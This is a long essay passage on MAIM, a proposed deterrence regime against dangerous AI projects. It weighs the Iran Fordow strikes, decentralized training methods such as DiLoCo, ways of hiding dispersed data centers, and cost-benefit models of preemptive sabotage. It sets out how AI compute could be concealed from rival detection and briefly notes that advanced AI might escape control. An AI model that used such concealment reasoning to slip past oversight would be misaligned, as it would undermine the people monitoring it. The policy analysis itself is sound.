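Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program, which offers the best test of what happens when a rival knows about a site but has difficulty destroying it. Iran enriched uranium with thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges, which raise the proportion of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power plants need much less enrichment than weapons do, so outsiders had to judge Iran's intentions as well as locate its enrichment sites.

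An exiled Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002. Iran had designed its main underground halls for about 50,000 centrifuges. In September 2009 the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that Iran was building another plant at Fordow, inside a mountain near the city of Qom, with room for about 3,000. Western intelligence agencies had been watching the work for some time, and Iran only began enriching uranium there more than two years after the announcement. Although Fordow had been discovered, the rock above its halls protected them from most conventional weapons.

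No state bombed Fordow for nearly sixteen years after the announcement. A 2015 agreement stopped enrichment there and gave inspectors regular access. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran resumed enrichment at the site the following year. In June 2025 Israel began a bombing campaign against Iran's nuclear program, but it had no conventional bomb that could reach the deepest halls. The United States had one, and on June 22 it struck Fordow, Natanz and a site at Isfahan.

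Estimates of the damage varied. President Trump said the strikes had obliterated the main enrichment sites. A leaked early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency put the setback at only months, while the Pentagon said in July that it was one to two years. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months, but by the autumn his agency had seen no sign of this. The White House's National Security Strategy, published late that year, described the program as significantly degraded.

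The strikes also left inspectors unable to verify the location of about 440 kilograms of uranium that Iran had enriched to 60%, a short step from weapons grade. In February 2026, eight months after the American strikes, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

This history gives MAIM's proponents some support. The United States was willing to bomb a hardened site on the territory of a hostile state, and being inside a mountain did not protect Fordow. Iran's direct response to the American strikes was limited to firing missiles at an American base in Qatar after giving warning, and a ceasefire followed within a day or so. Hardening also greatly reduced capacity, since Fordow had room for only about 6% as many centrifuges as the Natanz design.

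An AI developer would find that loss of scale harder to accept. A few thousand centrifuges can produce enough material for a bomb, and they need little electricity and cooling. A data center with 6% of Colossus 2's computing capacity would have about 66,000 H100-equivalents, fewer than Epoch AI estimates for Horinger. It could not match the leading sites unless better algorithms greatly reduced the computing needed.

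In other respects, an AI project would be harder to stop than Iran's program. A developer can copy a model's weights to another site before an attack, while the uranium that inspectors lost track of was heavy, hazardous and impossible to duplicate. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. If the United States or China considered striking the other, it could not expect retaliation to be limited to a few missiles fired with advance warning.

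The long wait before the strikes is also a problem for MAIM. The United States knew where Fordow was, worried about its purpose and developed a weapon that could reach it. It still preferred sanctions, sabotage and negotiation for more than fifteen years, and it bombed the plant only after Israel had weakened Iran's air defenses. That patience made sense while inspectors could visit and the program moved slowly. A state facing an intelligence recursion might have only months to decide whether to strike an opponent that could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

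## Spreading training across many sites

Iran enriched its uranium at two main plants, but an AI developer with enough money could divide one project among twenty data centers, or a hundred. A rival would have to find more sites (premise 1) and disable more of them to stop the project (premise 3). Whether a developer can do this without severely impairing its own work depends mainly on how often the sites have to exchange data.

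### Why training has favored one place

Developers usually split a training run in several ways at once. In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes a different batch of text. The training software works out how each batch would change the weights, averages these changes (called gradients) and applies the average to every copy, so the copies stay identical. If a copy is too big for one chip, developers also divide it among several, with some holding the early layers and others the later ones. These chips pass intermediate results back and forth many times within a single step.

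All this traffic needs very fast connections. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) gives speeds of hundreds of gigabytes per second for links inside a server and tens of gigabytes per second for links between servers. A typical home upload is more than a thousand times slower. At that speed, ordinary data-parallel training of a model like DeepSeek-V3 would take about 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* (2025).

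Training in lockstep is also fragile. No step can finish until every copy has contributed, so one slow or broken machine holds up all the others. On a single campus, the operator can swap in a spare and restart from a saved version. Spreading training across many sites adds links that can fail and leaves fewer people nearby to fix them.

### Exchanging updates less often

In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers showed that the copies do not have to stay identical at every step. Their method, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues introduced in *DiLoCo* (2023), works in rounds:

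1. Every site starts the round with the same weights.
2. Each site trains its own copy on its own data for many steps, perhaps 500, without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the starting weights, which gives the total change over the round.
4. The sites average these changes and use the average to update the starting weights. Everyone begins the next round from the result.

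For M sites, the average in the last step is:

average change = (1/M) × sum over all sites of (starting weights − new weights)

The update also carries over some momentum from earlier rounds, which works much better than simply averaging the weights. With eight workers, Douillard and colleagues matched the performance of fully synchronized training while communicating 500 times less.

DiLoCo still had to send all its data in one burst at the end of each round, and every site had to wait for the slowest one. A 2025 version called Streaming DiLoCo avoided the bursts by dividing the weights into fragments and sending them at different times while training continued. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) then removed the waiting. A central program collects fragments from whichever sites are ready, combines them, counting fragments from sites that have processed more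 data more heavily, and sends back the result. A site that drops out can catch up later.

Developers can also send less data in each exchange by rounding the numbers to a few bits, or by sending only the largest changes and saving the rest for later rounds. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) combined both techniques and shrank each exchange more than 146-fold.

### How slow a link can be

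A simple calculation shows how much difference this makes. A model with a trillion parameters (another word for weights), stored at two bytes each, takes up two trillion bytes, or 16 terabits. A link that carries 100 gigabits per second needs 160 seconds to send it. If each training step takes ten seconds, then:

extra time = 160 seconds ÷ (steps between exchanges × 10 seconds)

The run takes 17 times as long if the sites exchange data after every step, but only about 3% longer if they do so every 500 steps. The table also gives the extra time for a slower and a faster link.

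| Steps between exchanges | 1 gigabit per second | 100 gigabits per second | 10 terabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160,000% | 1,600% | 16% |
| 50 | 3,200% | 32% | 0.3% |
| 500 | 320% | 3.2% | 0.03% |

A developer can therefore spread a training run across sites by buying enormous bandwidth or by having the sites exchange data rarely. Even the one-gigabit link becomes usable if the sites exchange data every 500 steps and the developer compresses it a hundredfold, since the compression cuts 320% to 3.2%.

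The model leaves out several sources of delay. Averaging requires sending data out and back, and Avraham and colleagues note that a common method moves about twice the size of the gradients over each participant's link, so 3% could become 6%. Streaming can overlap most of that delay with computation. Signals also take about five milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers of fiber. This hardly matters when sites exchange data every hour or so, but *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026) warns that it can leave chips idle in ordinary data-parallel training over tens to hundreds of kilometers. In *Avoiding Cross-Datacenter Collective Congestion via Disaggregated Buffering*, Scazzariello, Rotman and colleagues (2026) found in simulations that long-distance traffic can also cause congestion when it meets local traffic on arrival, and that fixing this shortened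 each training step by up to 14%.

The most serious omission from the simple arithmetic is how much the model learns. Copies of a model diverge when they train separately, and averaging them wastes some of the work. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes a small model trained across three supercomputers that exchanged updates every 1,000 steps. Communication took only 6% of the time, so the run was a success by the simple arithmetic. But the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 34.7, compared with 28.2 for the same model trained in one place.

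The size of the learning penalty is disputed. Epoch AI reads one follow-up to DiLoCo as showing that going from one site to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the computing, and extrapolates that 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computing as one. By the same rule, 20 sites would need 1.8 times as much and 100 sites 2.5 times. However, the Decoupled DiLoCo paper found no meaningful loss with eight groups of chips on models of up to 9 billion parameters, and found that the method compares better with ordinary training as models grow. A developer could probably tolerate the penalty at eight sites, but the figure for 100 sites is a guess.

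### The largest dispersed runs

Several groups have trained models over the ordinary internet, mostly to pool computing that no single member could afford. The table compares three of these runs with Grok 4, which xAI trained in 2025. The computing figures for Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B use a standard approximation, 6 × parameters × tokens of training text.

| Run | Participants | Parameters and training text | Arithmetic operations | Efficiency |
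|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Up to 14 | 10 billion, 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²² | Computing 82% of the time |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | About 20 at a time | 72 billion, 1.1 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10²³ | Computing 94.5% of the time |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 330 over 40 days | 8.6 billion, 0.5 trillion tokens | 2.6 × 10²² | 63% of a centralized run |
| Grok 4 (2025) | One company | Not public | About 5 × 10²⁶ | – |

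Lidin and colleagues call Covenant-72B the largest run of its kind by both model size and computing. Each participant trained for 20 minutes at a time, then exchanged updates for about 70 seconds over a connection no better than a good household one, so it spent 94.5% of its time training. That figure accounts only for time lost to communication and doesn't measure how well the model learned. On standard tests, the model roughly matched LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023 and trained on nearly twice as much text. Participants didn't need permission to join, but each needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Eight chips fit in one server, so no satellite could have seen the training.

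Pluralis-8B used weaker hardware, and most of its contributors had consumer graphics cards with too little memory to hold the whole model. Avraham and colleagues therefore gave each contributor only a few layers and compressed the data passing between layers about a hundredfold. The run continued through 607 departures, but it was small, using little more than a twentieth of the computing that went into Covenant-72B.

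These runs are all tiny by frontier standards. Covenant-72B used about a thousandth as much compute as Grok 4, and the compute used in frontier runs has been growing about fivefold a year. Epoch AI puts the effective speed of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta at 3 × 10²⁰ operations per second, fast enough to do all of Covenant-72B's arithmetic in about half an hour. According to Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, the site could repeat GPT-4's training 23 times a month.

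The computing used to train models over the internet has grown about 20-fold each year, narrowing the gap with the frontier, but Epoch AI still thinks this kind of training is unlikely to reach the frontier this decade. The techniques could probably scale that far, but volunteers and small companies are unlikely to assemble enough chips. That is a good reason not to fear a superintelligence trained by hobbyists, but it is less reassuring about a government, which could order its own companies to combine chips they already have.

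Google has tested the same methods with better hardware and connections. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, using links of only two to five gigabits per second. This was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization. In tests on Google's Gemma 4 models, the dispersed method scored 64.1% on average, compared with 64.4% for the conventional one. In a simulation of eight data centers, the dispersed method needed 0.84 gigabits per second of bandwidth, while the conventional one needed 198. The 12-billion-parameter model is far smaller than frontier models, but Google also has some of the world's largest data centers.

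### Linked campuses

The largest companies can afford the more expensive option of laying enough fiber to keep distant campuses synchronized. They are doing so because a utility that can supply one gigawatt in a given place often cannot supply five.

Some frontier training already spans several sites. According to company statements collected in Lockwood's *Multicluster training*, Google trained the first Gemini models across multiple sites, and OpenAI used several clusters for GPT-4.5. Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. In late 2025, Microsoft linked its Fairwater campuses in Atlanta and Wisconsin, which are roughly 700 miles apart according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory*. TechInformed reports that the company had added 120,000 miles of fiber in a year. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a manager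 describes the result as "a network of sites supporting that one job". Microsoft is describing its own product, but its account is consistent with what Google and OpenAI have said.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem* describes how a company could train one model across 23 data centers, placed near underused gas power plants in the eastern United States and connected by 4,800 kilometers of fiber. Together the sites would draw more than 10 gigawatts and train a model with 72 trillion parameters. They would process each batch of data in about five seconds and then exchange updates in 0.22 seconds, so the run would take at most 5% longer than on one campus. Exchanging updates this quickly would require links of six petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building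 the data centers.

Epoch AI nevertheless expects companies to start by building the biggest single campuses they can. Spreading training across sites means more permits, more complicated software and more things that can break, and a future training method might need faster connections than any long-distance network can provide. Beyond about 10 gigawatts, Epoch AI expects companies to link sites that range from hundreds of megawatts to a few gigawatts each.

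Nobody could hide such a network. Even the smallest of the 23 sites would have 300 MW, more than the four cooled buildings at Horinger can support, and laying the fiber would mean digging along major highways. A rival could rely on premise 1 as much as before.

However, the project could be harder to stop, depending on how its sites work together. Losing one site halts a synchronized run until the operator reorganizes the work, while a decoupled run continues at the remaining sites. Decoupled DiLoCo tested this by simulating 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year. Ordinary training that could adapt to failures spent 58% of the time on useful work, compared with 88% for training in eight decoupled groups. The method was designed for hardware that fails at random and soon recovers, whereas an attacker might disable several sites at once for months. Even so, a decoupled run that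 lost two of its eight equal sites would keep about three quarters of its speed.

Linked campuses also make premise 2 harder to satisfy. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) explains that the network lets the company move different kinds of work between Fairwater sites to keep the chips busy. If a rival learned which campus was doing the most worrying work, that information might be out of date within a month.

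### Work that spreads more easily

Much of an AI developer's work needs far less communication between sites than the training runs described so far. Serving customers is the clearest case, since each site can answer questions with its own copy of the model. Reinforcement learning is nearly as easy to spread, because the machines that generate attempts can use weights that are a few steps out of date.

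Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, later used this approach for INTELLECT-2. More than 800 nodes on the internet helped improve a 32-billion-parameter model, and the machines generating attempts used four times as much computing as those updating the weights. Large data centers can do the same over longer distances. In a test described in *TensorHub* (2026), one data center updated the weights while another generated the attempts. With an ordinary transfer, each generating chip waited 7.8 seconds for new weights. When the first machines to receive the weights passed them on locally, the others waited less than half a second.

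A developer could therefore keep the tightly connected work on one campus and scatter the rest. Suppose a project the size of Colossus 2 uses 70% of its computing to generate attempts, as can happen when the attempts are very long. The central campus would still need about 330,000 H100-equivalents and 280 MW. A rival could easily find that campus, but it would hold only 30% of the project's computing.

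An intelligence recursion would be easier to spread across many sites than conventional training. The AI researchers could run anywhere with enough chips, and they would exchange text and results instead of terabits of weights. The largest experiments and the training of each successor would still need big clusters or one of the methods above. Keeping copies of the weights at many sites would also give a rival's spies more places to steal them from.

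### Hiding a dispersed project

A developer that wants to hide its sites has to make each one small, and the number of chips it needs then rises quickly. Divided equally among 100 sites, Colossus 2 would need about 9.5 MW at each, just under the 10 MW threshold for reliable detection by satellite. But huge fiber links would draw attention, so the hidden sites would have to communicate rarely, which makes training less efficient. By Epoch AI's rule, it would take about 300 such sites, with 3.3 million H100-equivalents in total, to learn as much as Colossus 2 could in the same time. That is more than three times the roughly one million chips that might be untraced worldwide. A better training method could greatly reduce the loss of efficiency, but even with no loss the project would need nearly all of those chips.

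A smaller project looks much more feasible. To match a single site of 100,000 H100-equivalents, a developer would need about 17 sites with 10,000 each. With Nvidia's B200 or B300 chips, each site would draw about 8.5 MW. The project would need about 68,000 of these chips in total, or about 15% of the number that smugglers are thought to have brought into China in 2024 and 2025. The sites could exchange updates over commercial internet connections and would resemble many ordinary data centers. But the developer would have to recruit staff for 17 buildings, and any of those employees might reveal the project.

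A state could plausibly hide 100,000 H100-equivalents even at a single site. Spreading the computing across many sites requires about 70% more chips, but it makes the computing easier to hide, and finding one building would not expose the rest.

### The chance of finding every site

Suppose a rival has a 95% chance of finding each site, independently of the others. Its chance of finding all n sites is 0.95^n, which falls as n grows. If the sites are equal in size, the rival still finds 95% of the computing power on average, however many sites there are.

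| Number of equal sites | Chance of finding all of them | Average share of computing found | Chance of finding at least 90% of the computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 77% | 95% | 77% |
| 20 | 36% | 95% | 92% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 95% | 99% |

The second column shows that a rival would struggle to carry out a threat to stop all training. With 20 sites, it will probably miss at least one, and with 100 it almost certainly will. To have a 90% chance of finding all 100, it would need a 99.9% chance of finding each one. It also would not know when it had found every site, because it would not know how many there were.

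Attackers can still threaten to slow a project that is spread across many sites. Going from 20 sites to 100 raises the chance of finding at least 90% of the computing power, because lucky and unlucky searches tend to cancel out. Suppose a developer needs 20 sites for three months to train a model, and only one site survives an attack. That site alone would need five years to do the whole job. New chips would probably arrive long before then, so the real delay would depend more on how fast the developer could rebuild. *Can the U.S. and China deny AI* suggests thinking of physical attacks as a delay of very roughly one to five years, and describes relying on them for an indefinite stalemate as extremely risky.

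Even the weaker threat can become less effective late in the run. If the run is 90% complete and the surviving site has a recent copy of the weights, that site can finish the rest in six months. A rival that strikes late therefore has to find nearly all the sites to cause a long delay, whereas finding most of them would be enough early in the run.

The calculation assumes that discoveries are independent, which is unlikely. One developer's hidden sites would probably share a supplier, a front company or a design for disguising the cooling. In the extreme case, one document lists every site, and the rival has a 95% chance of obtaining it but no other way to find the sites. The rival then has a 95% chance of finding all of them, whether there are five or 500, and a 5% chance of finding none. Finding none would be practically impossible if discoveries were independent. A shared disguise would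 be just as dangerous for the rival, since an analyst fooled by one building would probably be fooled by the rest.

The 95% figure is an assumption, and a generous one for small sites. It would fall as the developer divided the project among more sites. Sites also differ in importance, and a developer would presumably put its most dangerous work where a rival was least likely to look. The 5% of the computing that the rival missed could therefore account for much more than 5% of the danger.

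### Whether dispersal defeats MAIM

Wildeford and Delaney cite dispersal as one reason MAIM lacks what made nuclear deterrence work. They argue that advances in distributed computing, or concealed data centers, might let a country develop AGI in relative secrecy. They also argue that as training becomes more decentralized, AI depends less on particular buildings, so targeted strikes would disrupt it less.

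The usual answer is that frontier computing remains concentrated. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on this point, and Delaney's review adds that defending the computing would take time and money, which could let China catch up. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz as saying that only about a dozen companies own enough computing for frontier models, even when all of a company's sites are counted together.

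The evidence on secrecy favors the reply. The dispersed projects near the frontier use giant campuses, while projects small enough to escape notice have used about a thousandth as much computing as a frontier model. The companies that own most of the chips are also well known, so splitting a cluster into ten does not by itself hide it.

Wildeford and Delaney's argument about sabotage is stronger. A dozen known owners can still have more sites than a rival could disable, and Google's experiments suggest that a training run can continue after losing some of them. A rival that can see all the sites can therefore watch the project and slow it, but may not be able to stop it. Companies have a commercial reason to spread training across sites, so this could happen even if no one is trying to escape deterrence.

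A reader commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article accepts that less centralized computing would weaken MAIM, but proposes that states that value mutual vulnerability could agree to keep their computing centralized. They could also impose some conditions without an agreement, for example by threatening to sabotage a large underground data center during construction.

The proposal is coherent but demanding. The leading state would have to keep its best projects exposed and tell its companies to turn down available electricity at other sites. Enforcement would be even harder. A rival could notice petabit fiber links between campuses, but the bandwidth in Google's simulation, less than one gigabit per second, would blend into a data center's ordinary traffic. Enforcing a ban on joint training would therefore require knowing what the sites were computing. A limit on the size and number of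 sites would be easier to check from outside, although a state could still cheat by building small sites and not declaring them.

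## Whether mutual vulnerability keeps the peace

If a state kept its AI computing on a few large, lightly protected campuses, its rivals could attack them at any time. MAIM's proponents think this exposure would make developers hold back (premise 4) without provoking an attack (premise 5). Proponents and critics both appeal to the Cold War, when two hostile superpowers lived for decades with the means to destroy each other, but they disagree about which part of that arrangement kept the peace.

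### What the superpowers left exposed

*Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, stresses shared vulnerability and takes as its precedent the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in May 1972. The treaty restricted missile defenses because a country that could shoot down most incoming warheads might attack first and expect to survive the retaliation. It limited each side to two defensive sites with 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol reduced that to one site. By the same reasoning, a state that fortified its data centers could race for superintelligence without fearing sabotage, so the paper advises against fortifying them.

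However, the treaty's original terms let each country defend its capital and one field of missile silos. When the protocol limited each country to one of these, the Soviet Union kept its defenses around Moscow, while the United States kept a site in North Dakota that guarded missiles. Both countries also had missiles in hardened silos and on submarines, so either could have retaliated even after an attack that killed most of its citizens.

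Mazarr considers this protected ability to retaliate to be the real source of the peace, and writes that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD." A guest interviewed by 80,000 Hours about AI and nuclear deterrence also calls second-strike capability the central pillar of deterrence.

The argument dates from the 1950s, when many people assumed that nuclear weapons on both sides had made war unthinkable. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at RAND, objected in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959) that weapons cannot deter a surprise attack unless they can survive it. The surviving forces would also have to receive the order to retaliate, reach the enemy's territory and get through its defenses. American bombers sat on airbases that Soviet planners could locate, so a surprise attack might have destroyed many of them on the ground. Wohlstetter also pointed out that striking first could be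 a sensible choice for a Soviet leader if waiting looked more dangerous.

The economist Thomas Schelling showed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how fear alone could start a war. A householder with a gun comes downstairs and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. Two states with vulnerable missiles are in much the same position. Schelling concluded that measures against surprise attack should protect weapons rather than people. A state that expects its weapons to survive has less need to strike first, and the exposure of its cities to retaliation gives it a reason not to attack.

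The comparison with MAIM fails here because destroying a frontier training site removes the danger the rival fears, at least for a while. Destroying a city would not have made the attacker safer, since the other side's missiles would still have been there. MAIM therefore exposes the asset in dispute, which is more like leaving bombers on an open airfield than leaving a city undefended.

The comparison with bombers is also imperfect, in a way that favors MAIM. If China destroyed every American data center, American nuclear submarines could still retaliate. Neither country has to attack the other's data centers first to avoid being disarmed, so Schelling's burglar problem is much milder. The pressure to strike comes mainly from the rival project's progress, which might make a later strike impossible.

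That advantage could disappear as armed forces come to depend on AI. Delaney notes that AI infrastructure is already tied to economic and military power, so an attack on it might seem more escalatory than the attacker intended. A country that needed its data centers in order to fight would have reason to act before losing them.

### First strikes with and without retaliation

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the nuclear side of this contrast as a formula. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers a state whose first strike has a chance π of disarming its enemy. Success brings a prize worth V, and failure brings retaliation that costs D. The attempt also has a fixed cost, I. Striking is worthwhile only if the prize is larger than:

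V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

If D is 100 and I is 1, a state with a 90% chance of success would strike for a prize of about 12. With a 10% chance, it would need 910. Making retaliatory forces harder to destroy therefore deters even a very ambitious attacker.

In the paper's version of the race to AGI, nothing comparable restrains the leader. The first state to build an AGI it controls dominates all the others, so no rival can threaten it afterwards. Holding back doesn't reduce the risk of a global catastrophe either, because the other state carries on. This conclusion is about the temptation to build AGI first, not the temptation to bomb data centers, and it depends on domination being complete. If the loser still had working nuclear missiles, the winner would have to take them into account.

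Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work, and judge that MAIM lacks four of them and may lack the other three.

| Feature of nuclear deterrence | Under MAIM |
|---|---|
| A clear red line | Missing, because no single step in AI development resembles a missile launch |
| Attacks that the victim can see coming | Missing, because a state may not see a project or may misjudge its abilities |
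| Clear attribution | Missing, because advanced AI could imitate another country's methods |
| Ability to retaliate survives a first strike | Uncertain |
| Retaliation is very likely to succeed | Uncertain, because a developer could rebuild or move its project |
| Weapons stay under their owner's control | Uncertain, because advanced AI might escape control |
| Both sides understand the arrangement | Missing so far |

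Hendrycks and Khoja find such checklists unhelpful. They point out that nuclear deterrence has lasted even though reality has strained its assumptions. They also say MAIM would have to hold only for some years, until states could move to a deterrence regime they could verify.

As they argue, sabotage can ruin a training run without anyone tracing it, but attribution still matters for keeping the peace. Their plan relies partly on mild sabotage to warn a developer that it has gone too far. A developer that blames the damage on a software fault will miss the warning, and one that blames the wrong country may retaliate against that country. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it has little hope of competing. The United States could therefore punish China for a Russian operation.

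### When a strike looks worth its cost

A simple model shows how visibility affects the decision to strike. Let s be the chance that a strike works, p the chance that the rival's project would otherwise bring ruin, L the loss from that ruin and C the cost of the war that a strike would start. A state that does nothing faces an expected loss of p × L. If it strikes, it pays C and still faces that loss whenever the strike fails, for a total of C + (1 − s) × p × L. Striking is therefore the less costly choice if:

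s × p × L > C

Dividing by s × L gives the threshold p must exceed. The table sets L at 100 and shows the threshold at three levels of cost. The lowest cost could represent covert sabotage that the victim never traces.

| Chance that the strike works | Cost of 1 | Cost of 10 | Cost of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 20% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 5% | 50% | Never worthwhile |

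If a strike means a loss of 10 for the attacker, a state that expects its strike to work 80% of the time will attack when it sees more than a 12.5% chance of ruin. If it expects the strike to work only 20% of the time, that chance must exceed 50% before it attacks. When a state would lose little by sabotage, even slight suspicion makes it worthwhile, which may be why players in the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes turn to it so readily.

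A strike is more likely to succeed when data centers are visible, because a state can only hit what it can find. A developer that knows its sites are easy to find and damage cannot dismiss a threat as a bluff. But the condition that makes the threat credible also makes a strike tempting. A rival willing to attack a dangerous project may also attack one that only looks dangerous.

Schelling later observed, in *Arms and Influence* (1966), that a threat to shoot someone who takes another step works only if it comes with an assurance not to shoot if the person stops. In the model, holding back protects a developer only if it brings the rival's estimate of the risk of ruin below the threshold at which the rival attacks. Suppose that threshold is 12.5% and the rival thinks racing carries a 60% risk. If the rival puts the risk from ordinary commercial development at 5%, the developer can avoid an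 attack by holding back. If the rival puts it at 20%, it will attack either way, and the developer might as well race.

Knowing where a data center is can encourage an attack, while knowing what it does can prevent one. Imagine a campus with a 20% chance of housing a secret project that would certainly bring ruin, and an 80% chance of being harmless. A rival whose strike would work only 20% of the time leaves it alone. If better satellites raise the chance of success to 80%, the rival attacks, and four times out of five the site is harmless. If its spies can also find out what the campus is doing, it attacks only in the one case out of five where the project is there. The situation is least safe when a rival knows where everything is but very little about what it does, which is roughly the knowledge that satellites provide.

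The damage a war would do may matter more than either kind of visibility. If a strike were certain to bring a nuclear war as bad as the feared defeat, C would equal L and no strike would be worthwhile. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like harmless activity. States have fought preventive wars when they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, but superintelligence is still theoretical, and leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. That complacency could help prevent a war, but it could also leave them careless about losing control of AI.

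A developer's government could also deliberately make sabotage riskier for the attacker. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so even digital sabotage could risk nuclear retaliation. They describe a strategy in which the United States promises massive retaliation, hardens its data centers and makes it hard for rivals to see how far its AI has advanced. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without firm coordination on red lines.

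### The danger of a closing window

The model so far allows a state only to strike now or never. In practice it can also wait, and its choice depends on what it expects to know and be able to do later. Suppose L is still 100 and C is 10, p is 20%, and a strike today would work 80% of the time. Striking now then has an expected cost of 14. If the state waits a year and learns for certain whether the project is dangerous, it will need to strike only if the danger is real.

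| What the state expects | Expected cost of striking now | Expected cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| It will learn the truth in time, and the site will stay vulnerable | 14 | 6 |
| It will learn the truth in time, but a strike will then work only 20% of the time | 14 | 18 |
| It will learn the truth too late to act | 14 | 20 |
| The site is already hard to damage, and it will learn the truth in time | 26 | 18 |

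A state can be more patient when its rival's data centers are exposed. If a site will still be vulnerable next year, the state can wait to learn more before deciding whether to sabotage it. This is the best argument for MAIM's advice to leave data centers unprotected, but it holds only if the state can also find out what the data centers are being used for.

Hardening has the opposite effect while it is still in progress. The state sees that a strike next year would probably fail, so it attacks today on evidence it would otherwise consider too weak. Burying a data center would take years, so a rival would have plenty of time to feel this pressure. A company that gradually spreads its computing across many sites to find enough electricity could create the same pressure without meaning to.

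Once the hardening is complete, striking is again the worse choice for the rival. Its expected loss is 18, compared with 6 against a vulnerable site, but it has little to gain from an attack. A well-protected project may therefore avoid attack and also be very hard to stop. That outcome could be acceptable to someone who fears war above all, but not to someone who fears uncontrolled superintelligence.

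Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 shows how a deadline can hasten a strike. The reactor did not yet contain fuel, and the Israeli government argued that bombing it later would spread radioactivity over Baghdad. In 2012 Ehud Barak, then Israel's defense minister, similarly warned that Iran was approaching a "zone of immunity" as it moved centrifuges into the mountain at Fordow. Israel did not attack that year. It was running out of time to strike effectively on its own, but the United States had larger bombs and could still wait.

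American leaders also passed up a chance to attack a future great power's nuclear program before it tested a bomb. They considered striking China's program in 1963 and 1964, but in September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, preferring to let the test take place. Intelligence analysts had recognized the test site at Lop Nur in satellite images, yet they judged that China would probably lack the material for a bomb for at least the next few months. China exploded one on October 16. The United States learned to live with a nuclear-armed China, but a government that expected superintelligence to end its independence could not count on being able to adapt afterward.

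### The hair-trigger objection

In 2025 Rehman and two colleagues at RAND warned that MAIM could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", a phrase that one of them, Mazarr, repeats in his own essay. Because nobody would know exactly when a rival's project had become dangerous, each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity and might easily misread what it saw. Mazarr considers this MAIM's worst fault, because it commits both countries to starting a war under conditions neither can define.

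A limited strike could also be mistaken for the start of a larger attack. According to Delaney, China does not seem to have long-range missiles that could hit American data centers and that the United States would know to be non-nuclear. American officials would have to decide within minutes whether they faced an attack on a few buildings or a nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja again blame the race itself. They reject RAND's complaint that sabotage is unilateral and coercive, because they think those words describe a bid for total dominance much better. They also expect attitudes to change, as attitudes toward nuclear deterrence did after 1930, when most people would have found the idea absurd.

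The model shows that this reply is only partly right. The chance and scale of ruin do come from the race. But the chance that a strike works depends partly on whether states protect their data centers, and MAIM's proponents want states not to protect them, so they cannot blame the race alone for that part of the temptation to strike.

Hendrycks and Khoja's argument is stronger when they compare MAIM with the likely alternative. They write that "an opaque, heavily hardened race" would invite panic and uncontrolled escalation. In the table, a state that expects to learn the truth too late does prefer to strike now. MAIM's ladder of milder measures and its proposals for inspections would reduce the pressure to strike early if rivals adopted them.

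They are less convincing when they argue that a rival that hardens its project despite demands for transparency and repeated sabotage confirms its belligerent intentions. Any developer whose data centers had been attacked would want stronger protection, whether or not it hoped to dominate anyone. After Iranian drones damaged Amazon's data centers in the Gulf, even a cloud company with no interest in superintelligence had reason to invest in defenses. A government that treated such defenses as proof of a bid for power would see a greater danger just as its ability to respond was shrinking.

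Game theory gives some support to the claim that the race itself is unstable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Economic growth is highest if both cooperate, but each country does better by sabotaging its rival whatever the rival does, so both choose sabotage. Adding powerful new weapons or the option of a preemptive strike makes matters worse. So does repeating the game, which is surprising because the prospect of future punishment often encourages players to cooperate. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds dangers that both countries share, such as misuse or a loss of control.

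In Root's game, rational rivals end up sabotaging each other. This supports the forecast that states will sabotage one another, but it undermines the hope that sabotage will make them safe.

### Resilience as an alternative

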